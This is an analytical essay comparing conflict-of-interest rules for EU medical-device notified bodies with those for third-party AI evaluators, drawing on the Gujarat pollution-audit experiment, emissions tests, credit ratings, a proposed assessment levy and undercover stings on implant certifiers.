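These rules do little to weaken a notified body's incentive to keep its clients. An auditor on a fixed salary still knows that the maker can take its next product elsewhere, and that colleagues may lose their jobs if a big client leaves. The independence rules in Annex VII do not limit the share of its income that a body may earn from one client. The international ethics code for accountants at least requires a firm to act when a listed audit client supplies more than 15% of its fees two years running. Annex VII even strengthens the incentive slightly, because a notified body must show that it is economically viable in the long term, which for most means keeping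 enough paying clients.

### AEF-1 and the Forum's letter

Transluce, the non-profit lab now preparing its pilot at OpenAI, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The Forum published AEF-1 in December 2025. It comes with a checklist, which METR has filled in for some of its reports.

Much of AEF-1 concerns access, which is less of a worry for a notified body because it can refuse a certificate to a maker that withholds evidence. According to the summary in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), an assessor needs at least open-ended query access, so that it can choose its own prompts, and ideally access to the model's internals. It also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. It should control the scope, the methods and how the results are presented. A client's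 right to redact, which Anthropic had over METR's reports, is hard to reconcile with that control.

Section 2.2 requires that the developer did not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires only that the assessor has disclosed potential conflicts of interest, including equity stakes and current jobs. An assessor can therefore meet it by reporting a team member's conflict, without taking that person off the project.

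The AI Evaluator Forum went further in its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which concerns assessors who work inside a developer. Frontier developers should not own or govern these assessors or have other significant business with them. No payment or other reward may depend on the findings. Assessors should keep full editorial control, and should mitigate conflicts of interest as well as disclose them.

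Some assessors have stricter rules of their own. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from taking part in that company's evaluation. Apollo also turns down grants and investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate, but asks them to pay a market rate for the work.

### The loopholes in AEF-1

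Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (December 2026) looks for loopholes in AEF-1. It opens with an invented evaluator who co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to evaluate AI systems. Their father has backed the company and funds the evaluator through his charity. While the evaluator is assessing the company, his sister offers him a well-paid job there. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

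This criticism applies more to the checklist than to AEF-1 as a whole. The general condition in section 2.4 covers potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, which plainly include a job offer from the company being evaluated. An honest evaluator would report the offer. But a checklist is mainly useful against less honest evaluators, who could answer every question on this one truthfully and still mislead the reader.

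The question on employment is whether staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Bak-Coleman objects that it misses people who have just left the company, recently advised it or are discussing a job there. The wording bears this out, and the post gives an example of each:

- One of METR's evaluators on its October assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR could still answer "No". Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures, so METR told its readers more than the question required.
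- A researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. The checklist for that report does not mention it.
- A consultant to OpenAI contributed to its safety documentation for GPT-4o and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.

The three-year bar in Annex VII would have kept the former employee and the consultant off those projects. It would not have covered the job talks, which a notified body would have had to resolve under its general duty. Scientific journals also look back several years; *PNAS*, for example, counts interests from the 48 months before submission.

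Bak-Coleman also points out that section 2.2 mentions only control by the developer under evaluation. One developer could therefore control another's assessor without breaching it, though the assessor would have to disclose any equity stake. Bak-Coleman is again right about the wording, and the gap looks like an oversight, since the employment question does include competitors. The example is Goodfire, which OpenAI has named as one of its embedded assessors and in which Anthropic invested in April 2025. The public announcements don't suggest that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and Anthropic may have sold its stake. Still, a notified body partly owned by a rival of the maker it assessed would struggle to meet the requirements of Annex VII.

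Another complaint is that AEF-1 is too lenient about relatives, friends and colleagues. It covers shares that a spouse or dependant holds directly, but the invented evaluator's sister is neither. Because the rule is about shares, it also does not cover a spouse who sits on the developer's board.

Bak-Coleman's remaining objections concern future access and donors. An assessor that wants a developer to give it access again has a reason to be lenient. AEF-1 cannot prevent this, and neither can Annex VII, because notified bodies still want their clients' next contracts. Longer agreements would help somewhat, and Adan and colleagues recommend written terms that last several years. Section 2.2 does not cover a philanthropist who owns shares in a developer and funds its assessor, because the philanthropist is not the developer. Section 2.4's general condition might cover this case if the assessor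 knows about the shares and considers them relevant.

| Issue | Notified bodies (Annex VII and ISO/IEC 17065) | AI assessors (AEF-1 and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Independent of the maker and of its competitors | The developer may not control the assessor; the assessor discloses a competitor's stake |
| Other business | No consultancy on what is under assessment, including through linked organisations | No other significant commercial business with frontier developers (letter) |
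| Pay | Staff pay may not depend on results | No payment to the assessor may depend on findings (letter) |
| Former employees | Barred from assessing their old employer for three years | The checklist question covers only current jobs |
| Known conflicts | The body investigates, resolves and documents them | The assessor discloses them; the letter adds mitigation |
| Second opinion | Someone outside the evaluation makes the decision | Several assessors, free to say where they disagree (letter) |
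| Access | The body can refuse a certificate if evidence is missing | Minimum access, computing power and time |
| Enforcement | A public authority can suspend or withdraw the body's designation | The assessor fills in its own checklist |

As written, the Forum's letter is about as strict as EU law on side business. It is stricter on pay, because it covers the assessor's income as well as staff salaries. But enforcement probably matters more. A notified body that ignores the rules can lose the right to do the work, whereas an AI assessor that ignores AEF-1 mainly risks public criticism.

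### Accenture and Anthropic

*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Accenture would red-team Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Stanciuc adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

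Accenture does not need the money, since even if it received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Its use of Anthropic's products is a bigger problem. If Accenture's evaluators concluded that Claude was unsafe for large companies, Accenture would have to rethink its own software work and explain itself to any clients it had installed Claude for.

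Annex VII lets a notified body buy devices it needs for its own operations, but not supply or install what it assesses. The 'own operations' exception might excuse Accenture's internal use of Claude Code. Giving the work to Faculty would not help, because the independence rules also apply to the larger organisation. The arrangement also seems to fail the AI Evaluator Forum's test of no other significant commercial business, published on the day Anthropic announced the partnership.

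Under Anthropic's own test, set out in October, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture easily meets the financial requirement. Whether it meets the operational one is less clear, because so many of its programmers use Claude Code.

### Assessors with products to sell

Some AI assessors also sell software. Apollo Research's website promotes a line of monitoring work and a product called Watcher. A finding from its work at OpenAI that nobody can reliably detect a model's subversive reasoning would be good publicity for anyone who sells monitoring. If a developer already used the assessor's monitor, the incentive would reverse, because a bad result would reflect badly on the assessor's own product.

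None of this suggests that Apollo would distort its findings. But its published rules cover pay, grants, investments and personal financial interests, not the sale of products to companies it tests. A simple rule would bar an assessor from evaluating a system that includes its own software, and from selling protective software to a developer for some period after testing that developer's systems. The first half follows directly from the ban on assessing one's own work. The second could be expensive for small firms, since a product may be their steadier source of income.

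Transluce also has a product, Docent, which analyses the behaviour of AI agents. Docent is a research tool, not a safeguard, so there is less reason to worry that alarming findings would increase its sales. A conflict would arise if OpenAI used Docent in the alignment evaluations that Transluce is about to judge.

### METR's friends and neighbours

METR has very little side business and many personal ties, the opposite of Accenture. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the rules for accountants, who normally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated.

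Curi reports a more specific case, METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that he joined after the investigation had ended. That timing would satisfy a rule against the two roles overlapping. Under a rule that also covered pending appointments, it would matter when discussions about the board seat began.

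METR generally replies that it takes no funding from frontier developers. That is a good answer to the charge that it depends on developers' fees, but most of the criticism concerns friendships, marriages and careers. METR also accepts help in kind. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic let METR use its models for free in the October assessment, mostly for data analysis. In their study of who controls the resources for evaluations, Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, but a provider's credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them.

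Donors may have their own interests. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traces how wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities that fund many of the Forum's twelve members. People also move between these organisations. For example, Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Brundage and colleagues list him as a co-author from AIUC, the start-up that certifies and insures AI agents. AIUC has given money to AVERI, the institute Brundage set up to promote AI auditing, and so have employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder.

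Bak-Coleman quotes a useful test from METR's conflict policy, under which staff should write down the conflicts in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have materially less trust in the assessment. Bak-Coleman thinks the network of funders and former colleagues fails this test, and asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspected them. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, but it does not show that anyone changed a finding. The best evidence of METR's impartiality is its public disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold, though a single disagreement is limited evidence.

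Critics also object to some assessors' links with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into reducing risks from AI. This worry partly contradicts the one about friends at AI companies, because friendship might make an assessor lenient, while a belief that AI could cause a catastrophe might make it harsh. Kalkar and colleagues think that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts but that political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain. Certifiers of implants rarely face this problem, because few people hold strong political views about implants. The AI Evaluator Forum's request for several assessors with differing viewpoints is a reasonable response, provided they do not all come from the same circle.

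### Is the pool of experts too small?

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the AI research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. This is probably true, and it supports letting assessors hire such people. But it doesn't justify letting assessors leave a recent job off the checklist, since disclosure doesn't reduce the number of experts available.

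Even a bar on assessing one's former employer would exclude fewer evaluators than it seems to. Suppose there are 200 qualified evaluators, and 80 of them left one of five frontier developers in the last three years, 16 from each. A rule that excluded all recent employees of AI companies would remove 40% of the pool. A rule like the one in Annex VII, which only bars people from assessing their own former employer, would remove 8% for any one developer. A small team might still lose the one person who understands a developer's systems, but it could borrow someone from another team. Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia and subcontracting where one organisation lacks the expertise, and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and assessors.

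Other fields that depended on a few specialists often kept them involved but limited what they could decide. The people who know most about a new heart device may well have worked with its maker. Bak-Coleman cites American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology rules that let an expert with a relevant tie to a company, including a competitor, join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that tie affects. US law also lets the FDA waive an expert's financial conflict and put them on an advisory committee when it needs the expertise badly enough, and the agency publishes the waiver.

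AI assessors could easily copy this. Someone who recently left OpenAI could explain to a team how the company's training works and which documents to ask for, while people without such ties judged the evidence and signed the report. METR's team at Anthropic amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny. Dividing the work this way would be harder for a team that small, but a reviewer from another organisation could make the final judgement.

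Friendships are harder to manage this way because people across the whole field are friends with one another. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotation, which can reduce familiarity and the risk that a developer gradually wins over its assessor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors, who work full-time at power plants, to another site after several years. METR and Apollo Research could swap developers every couple of years. Each would lose some time learning how its new developer works, but it could also check for problems the other had missed.

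## Does it change the findings when the client picks and pays the assessor?

If METR and Apollo Research rotated between developers, the developers would still choose their assessors and, in many cases, pay them. The best evidence on whether that matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where four economists and the state regulator changed who picked and paid the pollution auditors at about half of the factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors under the old system routinely reported illegal pollution as legal, and that most of this stopped under the new one.

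### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state's Pollution Control Board a yearly audit. Under the old system, the plant hired and paid an audit firm, whose staff were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons to sample waste water and chimney gases. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams needed four qualified members and a new certificate every two years, and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, so the rules already required rotation. The Board could also strike off an auditor who filed false readings.

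The Board didn't trust the results, and hardly anyone else did. Plants that reported a price paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Most of the plants were textile factories, so many auditors cannot have taken all the samples they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to use private auditors. The control group of 240 plants kept the old system. The other 233, the treatment group, got a new one for 2009 and 2010:

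- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money that the researchers had raised.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These back-checks covered the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

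Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants, without warning the auditors or telling the Board. The researchers could then compare reported and true pollution under both systems.

| Measure | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| Chimney dust readings that auditors placed just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Chimney dust readings that back-checks placed there | 19% | 14% |
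| Excess of legal readings in audits over back-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

Auditors at control plants reported 93% of the chimney dust readings as legal, but back-checks found 59% over the limit. The auditors seldom claimed that a plant was spotless. A reading just under the limit was easy to invent and unlikely to attract attention. Some false reporting continued at the treatment plants (first two rows), but false reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

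Audit firms reported differently when their incentives changed, even with the same people, training and equipment. Some firms, 15 out of 34 in the second year, worked in both groups, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading at a treatment plant than at a control plant, so the difference between the groups wasn't simply a result of honest firms volunteering for the new system.

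Treatment plants also polluted less than control plants. About six months after the last audits, their pollution readings averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the readings). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network the economists belong to, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollution. That slightly overstates the result, because the effect on air pollution was small enough to be chance. A few very dirty control plants also widened the gap, which shrinks by a third to a half when the researchers cap the highest readings.

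The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the Board. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Honest audits reduced pollution where the Board was likely to act on them.

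Gujarat made much of the new system permanent in January 2015. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the experiment, lists random assignment of auditors, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors among the changes. According to J-PAL, plants now pay the fixed fee, and software assigns the auditors so that neither they nor officials can influence the choice. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes these changes as part of what the experiment tested. None of the three accounts lists the accuracy bonus among the changes Gujarat adopted. Duflo and colleagues warn that two years may be too short to see the system's weaknesses, since back-checkers could eventually collude with auditors.

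### Which part of the package worked?

The researchers introduced the changes together because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. So the experiment shows that the package works much better than letting a client pick and pay an auditor whom hardly anyone checks, but not how much would have changed if the plants had only lost the right to choose their auditor.

A rough rule helps to explain how the parts support one another. An auditor gains by lying when

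F > p × R

where F is what a false report earns the auditor, p is the chance that someone exposes it, and R is the future income the auditor would then lose. Suppose a false report keeps a client worth 24,000 rupees, and exposure would cost the auditor 500,000 rupees in later work. If the chance of exposure is 2%, the expected loss is only 10,000 rupees and lying pays. If it is 20%, the expected loss is 100,000 rupees and lying does not pay.

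Random assignment and central payment lower F, because the plant can no longer reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract, although it can still offer a bribe. Back-checks raise p. A higher fee raises R, since an auditor who is struck off has more to lose. Each measure is weaker alone, because an auditor who faced no back-checks could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients without random assignment.

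There is some evidence about individual parts, though none of it is as good as the evidence for the package:

- Auditors at treatment plants reported more pollution from the start of the first year, before the accuracy bonus existed, so the bonus cannot explain the whole effect.
- When the bonus began, the pollution they reported jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to its earlier trend. This suggests that the bonus helped, but something else may have changed at the same time.
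- More money alone probably did little. Firms that worked in both groups had the extra income whichever plant they were auditing, yet reported more honestly only at treatment plants.
- Audit firms that had recently had a control plant back-checked reported more accurately at control plants afterwards, even though those clients still picked and paid them.

The last result is tentative but encouraging for AI, because back-checks are probably the easiest part of the package to introduce. They do not require a new way of collecting money, and an outsider can repeat many tests of a model at little cost.

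### Smog tests, factory audits and credit ratings

Gujarat's auditors faced little supervision and sold a report that their clients wanted only because the law required it. Studies of other markets come closer to separating the effect of the client choosing the assessor from the effect of the client paying, although none of them used random assignment.

New York drivers could choose which private station tested their vehicle's emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28,001,355 of these tests at 11,423 stations, most of them repair shops. Stations could not compete by lowering the price of a test, but they could compete by being lenient, because a driver whose car passes may return for repairs, which are worth far more than the test.

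Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Leniency rose with each extra competitor up to the sixth. When they faced competition, new stations, which had few regular customers, were more lenient than established ones. Stations whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less to competition. Cleaner cars are unlikely to be the whole explanation for the higher pass rates, because competition had a larger effect on cars whose tests were easier to manipulate. A fixed fee evidently offers little protection while the client can still go elsewhere.

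Large brands often require audits of working conditions at their suppliers' factories, and either the brand or the supplier pays. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 of these audits in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid, when someone on the team had audited the factory before, and when the team had less experience or training. Fewer reported violations could also mean fewer actual violations, because factories that paid for their own audits may have been somewhat better, and factories visited again by the same auditor may have fixed earlier problems. Even so, the results are all consistent with the Gujarat experiment.

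Credit ratings are the best-known case. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that could not get the top rating from one agency could try another. Kalkar and colleagues recount that securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings, and that investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

In theory, competition can make this worse, because an agency with no rivals can give a low rating without losing the client. Bennett and colleagues cite models by Bolton and others in which a monopoly produces more accurate information than two competing firms. They also cite Becker and Milbourn, who found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the bond market.

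Duflo and colleagues describe a study in which Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Issuers paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This is stronger evidence about the effect of payment than the factory audits provide, because both agencies rated the same companies.

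### How far does this carry over to AI?

Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on AI assessors. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) lists how evaluators' independence affects the market among the questions that are hard to study empirically. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so researchers would learn little by assigning half of them to each system of choosing and paying assessors.

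But they could randomise individual assessments, with some assessors working under both systems, as in Gujarat. Suppose that 29% of an assessor's findings are false passes when developers pick and pay, and that a Gujarat-style package reduces this to 5%. An experiment would need about 40 independent findings in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible if several developers take part over a few years, but 40 findings by one team about one model would not be independent. Someone would also have to repeat the tests to learn which passes were false.

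Until then, the rule for when lying is profitable gives a rough idea of what to expect. An AI assessor has a lot to lose by displeasing a client. A certifier with 2,000 equally valuable clients loses 0.05% of its income when one leaves, while an AI assessor with five loses 20%. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors in other fields are commonly limited to earning 10% or 15% of their revenue from one client, and that assessors of frontier AI may find it hard to stay below such a limit. An assessor with equally valuable clients would need at least seven to stay under 15% and eleven to stay under 10%. It could reduce its dependence on each client by taking on work outside frontier AI, though that may create other conflicts of interest.

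Auditors in Gujarat were similarly dependent on their clients. In the first year, 42 firms produced 340 audits in the sample, about eight each, although some may also have had clients elsewhere. A typical auditor was therefore more like a small AI evaluator than a large European certifier.

Reputation is the main reason to expect better from AI assessors. A Gujarat plant needed an audit report for the Board, and few people outside would ever read it. An AI developer mostly wants an outside assessment because journalists, customers and lawmakers will read it, so an assessor those readers don't believe is of little use to the developer. Dropping a well-known assessor after a critical report would also make news, whereas a textile plant could change auditors without anyone noticing.

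Reputation helped only a little in the older cases. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat, but this was evidently not enough to keep most auditors honest. Rating agencies had famous names to protect and still gave top ratings to bad securities.

Concern for reputation is the least effective check on some of the judgements that matter most, because an assessor's reputation suffers only from errors that someone discovers. Outsiders can test a released model and may find a dangerous ability that an assessor missed. They usually cannot check an assessor's account of internal documents or of a model that the developer has not released. If an assessor wrongly says that a catastrophe is very unlikely, years may pass without one, and nobody will know that the assessor was wrong.

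Assessors also have a reputation among developers, who can see how an assessor treated their competitors. Even an unpaid assessor needs to be invited to assess the next model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this could lead assessors to soften their criticism. They can do so by choosing a narrower question or describing a worrying result as preliminary, without inventing any numbers.

The New York results are a problem for anyone who wants many more AI assessors. Brundage and colleagues have good reason to argue for a larger pool. But if developers keep choosing their own assessors, each new assessor also gives them another place to take their business, and newcomers without a reputation may be the most tempted to please them. It would be safer to change who picks and pays before the pool grows much larger. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternative payment models by the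 end of 2026. Anthropic's partnership with Accenture has instead committed a great deal of money to the existing payment model.

### A levy and an administrator

Kalkar and colleagues propose a detailed alternative in which AI companies pay for assessments through a compulsory levy, and an independent fund administrator chooses and pays the assessors. They borrow the idea partly from American drug regulation, where companies' fees help pay for the FDA's reviews of their products.

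Suppose a developer preparing to release a model has already paid its fee, which depends on the size of the company and the complexity of the assessment. The administrator invites approved assessors to bid, and each submits a plan that sets out the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence it will need. A committee first rejects plans that are technically inadequate or insecure, and only then compares prices. If several assessors qualify, the committee can rotate the work among them or hold a competition.

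The developer can object that the chosen assessor has a conflict of interest or lacks a necessary skill, but it cannot pick a replacement. The fund pays the assessor for completing each agreed stage, such as collecting the data and delivering the final assessment. The assessor earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

A separate oversight body then reviews some of the finished work, including a random sample, high-stakes cases and assessments that have drawn credible complaints. Assessors must redo poor work at their own expense and can lose their right to practise. The fund keeps a reserve to pay for repeat assessments. Neither the developers nor the original assessor can veto these repeats.

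| Arrangement | Who picks the assessor? | Who pays? | Who rechecks the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant, at a negotiated price | In practice, hardly anyone |
| Gujarat experiment | A lottery | A central pool, at a flat rate | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings |
| Gujarat since 2015 | Software, at random | The plant, at a fixed rate | Academic auditors |
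| AI assessor under a private contract | The developer | The developer | Nobody routinely |
| AI assessor with philanthropic funding | The developer, by granting access | Donors | Nobody routinely |
| Kalkar and colleagues' proposal | The fund administrator | Developers, through a levy | An oversight body, for a sample |

The proposal's main strength is that it covers all three columns. It differs from the Gujarat experiment in using bidding, which may matter because bidding brings back some of the price competition that encouraged Gujarat's auditors to skip their measurements, although the committee's technical review should catch the worst plans. A flat fee for each type of assessment would be simpler, but somebody has to set it correctly, since a fee that is too low brings back skipped tests and one that is too high wastes money.

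A committee is also easier to lobby than a lottery. A pure lottery would work badly for AI, because a team that is good at biosecurity may know little about deception in models, but the administrator could draw lots among teams it has already judged competent. The proposal also lacks an accuracy bonus, which would be hard to design for judgements about risk but could work for tests that someone else can repeat, such as the success rates of logged attacks.

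Speed is a more practical problem. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers average about two months between model releases. A full round of bids for each release would be slow, and each new assessor would have to learn how the developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where it takes time to get to know a client. For AI, the administrator could assign an assessor to cover all of a developer's major releases for two years, then replace it. The developer would still have no say in choosing the next one.

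Money is probably the smallest problem. The Gujarat fee was nearly double what plants had been paying, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. Frontier developers could easily afford a similar increase. Setting up the new bodies and keeping them independent would be harder. Assessors would all depend on one administrator instead of five developers, so developers or politicians who gained influence over it could affect every assessment. Kalkar and colleagues recommend outside audits of the fund and fixed terms for committee members, which would reduce that risk but not eliminate it.

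### Donors and voluntary funds

Philanthropic funding needs no new law. It stops the developer from paying the assessor, as the Gujarat experiment stopped plants from paying their auditors, but the developer still chooses who assesses it. Donors can also lose interest or favour particular risks. An assessor that gets most of its budget from one foundation is about as exposed as one that relies on a single developer, although the foundation usually has less reason to want a reassuring answer. Several donors with different interests would be better than one, and multi-year grants would make it easier for an assessor to publish findings that a donor dislikes.

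Developers could also pool their money voluntarily. Meta set up a similar fund on its own for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against decisions to remove or keep posts. It put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board over six years. The trust holds the members' contracts, so Meta cannot simply dismiss them. But as Kalkar and colleagues point out, the board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust. A developer could likewise let an AI fund run out of money.

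A voluntary fund would still be worth trying, particularly if developers committed the money for several years and let someone else assign the assessors. Anthropic favours pooled funding in principle and might join. The fund could also pay for back-checks from the beginning. But it could not make a developer accept an assessor it disliked. Plants in Gujarat were legally required to submit an audit, yet about 30% of those in the sample did not in a typical year. A frontier developer with no such duty can leave the fund. Illinois will require annual outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and a duty of that kind would give an administrator's choice of assessor some force.

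## How do clients shop for a favourable test?

A developer that chooses its own assessor can hire several and publish only the report it likes. This is an example of test-shopping, which means trying several assessors, tests or product versions and using only the favourable result. Test-shopping takes four main forms.

| Form | What an implant maker might do | What an AI developer might do |
|---|---|---|
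| Choosing a lenient assessor | Apply to the notified body known for asking few questions | Invite the evaluator least likely to criticise it |
| Moving on after a refusal | Take the same file to another notified body | End one engagement and start again with a different firm |
| Repeating a test until it passes | Send sample after sample to the laboratory | Rerun an evaluation, or enter several model variants, and report the best score |
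| Narrowing the scope | Leave the riskiest use out of the application | Submit the model without the tools its customers will give it |

A client that chooses a lenient assessor makes one application and gets one approval, so there is no record of a refusal or failed test that someone might find later. Car makers can choose among national approval authorities in much the same way. Reporters have twice gone undercover to see how easy it is to find a lenient notified body.

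### The hip implant that did not exist

In 2012 reporters working for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as a Chinese company with a new metal hip. Medical experts had designed it on paper to resemble a hip taken off the market in 2010 for safety reasons. The reporters approached 14 of the EU's 78 notified bodies, according to *Undercover action*, by the journal's editor (Godlee, 2012). Only four raised concerns about the implant, according to Mesh Medical Device News Desk, a site that covers faulty devices.

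What the others offered varied:

- A Slovak body received the full dossier and a payment. It was happy with the design and said it would approve the hip, subject to manufacturing documents and a factory visit.
- A Czech body also gave provisional approval, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*, although Godlee mentions only one such approval. A representative there told the reporters that the body was on the manufacturer's side, not the patients'.
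- In Seoul, a firm that called itself the exclusive partner of a Czech notified body gave the reporters a sales presentation. Cohen (2012), in *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, describes it as a promise to more or less guarantee access to the European market, at a "competitive" fee.
- Two Turkish bodies said they would loosen their requirements to speed things up, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*.

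The exercise resembled a proficiency test with a planted flaw, and a score of four out of 14 is poor. But most of these conversations took place before anyone had a file to review, and salespeople are often more optimistic than reviewers. The certification company SGS told the *Telegraph* that its technical review would have caught the problem. The newspaper had also named Hungary among the countries with willing bodies. However, Hungary's Ministry of Human Resources reported in *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate* that Hungarian bodies had issued no certificate, signed no contract and made no offer, because they had too little information about the device.

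The Slovak approval is the strongest evidence, since somebody there had read the dossier and accepted a dangerous design. But the institute never issued a certificate, and there was no factory for it to visit. Its director accused the reporters of manipulating the evidence. According to The Slovak Spectator's *Slovakia accused of licensing dangerous replacement joints made in Asia* (2012), the office that oversaw the institute defended it by saying the talks were only non-binding "consultations". That may be true, but such consultations also make shopping easy, because a client can consult several bodies, learn which one is relaxed about the design, and apply only there. The other bodies never formally refuse the design, so they have no refusal to report.

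### The mandarin net

Two years later the Dutch consumer programme *Radar* cut up the net from a bag of mandarins, photographed it and presented it as a pelvic mesh, an implant that holds organs in place after a prolapse. Jet Schouten, the journalist behind the idea, recalls in ICIJ's *How reporting on the medical device industry has changed* (2023) that the assessors saw no problem with selling it. The team had prepared a brochure and a technical file. They based the product on four meshes that different manufacturers were selling or had sold in Europe, according to the programme's text, copied in FiDA Advocate's *Dutch TV Exposes Farce of Pelvic Surgical Mesh Regulation* (2014). Carl Heneghan, a professor of evidence-based medicine at Oxford, wrote a report on the net's advantages. The Wisbech Standard describes footage in which officials at TÜV Austria, a notified body, examine that report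 and foresee "no problem" with a CE mark.

TÜV Austria's *Rectificatie televisie-uitzending 'Radar', 1-12 & 8-12-2014* (2014) disputes nearly everything about the broadcast. It says that the team visited TÜV Austria, BSI, Eurofins and Kiwa Meyer. It also says that TÜV Austria had only made a preliminary review of the documents, and had given the reporters a list of 14 objections on camera. The documents contained no risk analysis and no evidence that the mesh met the basic legal requirements, which include sterility and compatibility with the body. A full assessment, according to TÜV Austria, would have required at least 80 hours of work, an outside expert and a visit to the factory. TÜV Austria had also asked several times for a sample of the mesh and never got one.

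BSI was a rather different kind of target. BSI said in its reply, which the programme published as Radar's *Reactie*, that the hidden camera had filmed a three-day training course for manufacturers and that the broadcast used less than three minutes of it.

Later accounts were less careful about how far the attempt got. Lenzer (2018), in *Medical device industry*, overstated it, writing that Schouten had convinced notified bodies that the netting was surgical mesh. The French manufacturers' association understated it, saying in Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *La réplique des fabricants* that the attempt had ended well before the notified body began even basic checks. By then, TÜV Austria had reviewed the file and billed for the review. Its staff probably treated the net as a product with missing paperwork and expected the client to supply the rest. The net was still far from being certified,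 but the staff's optimism about an implant they had never seen is worrying.

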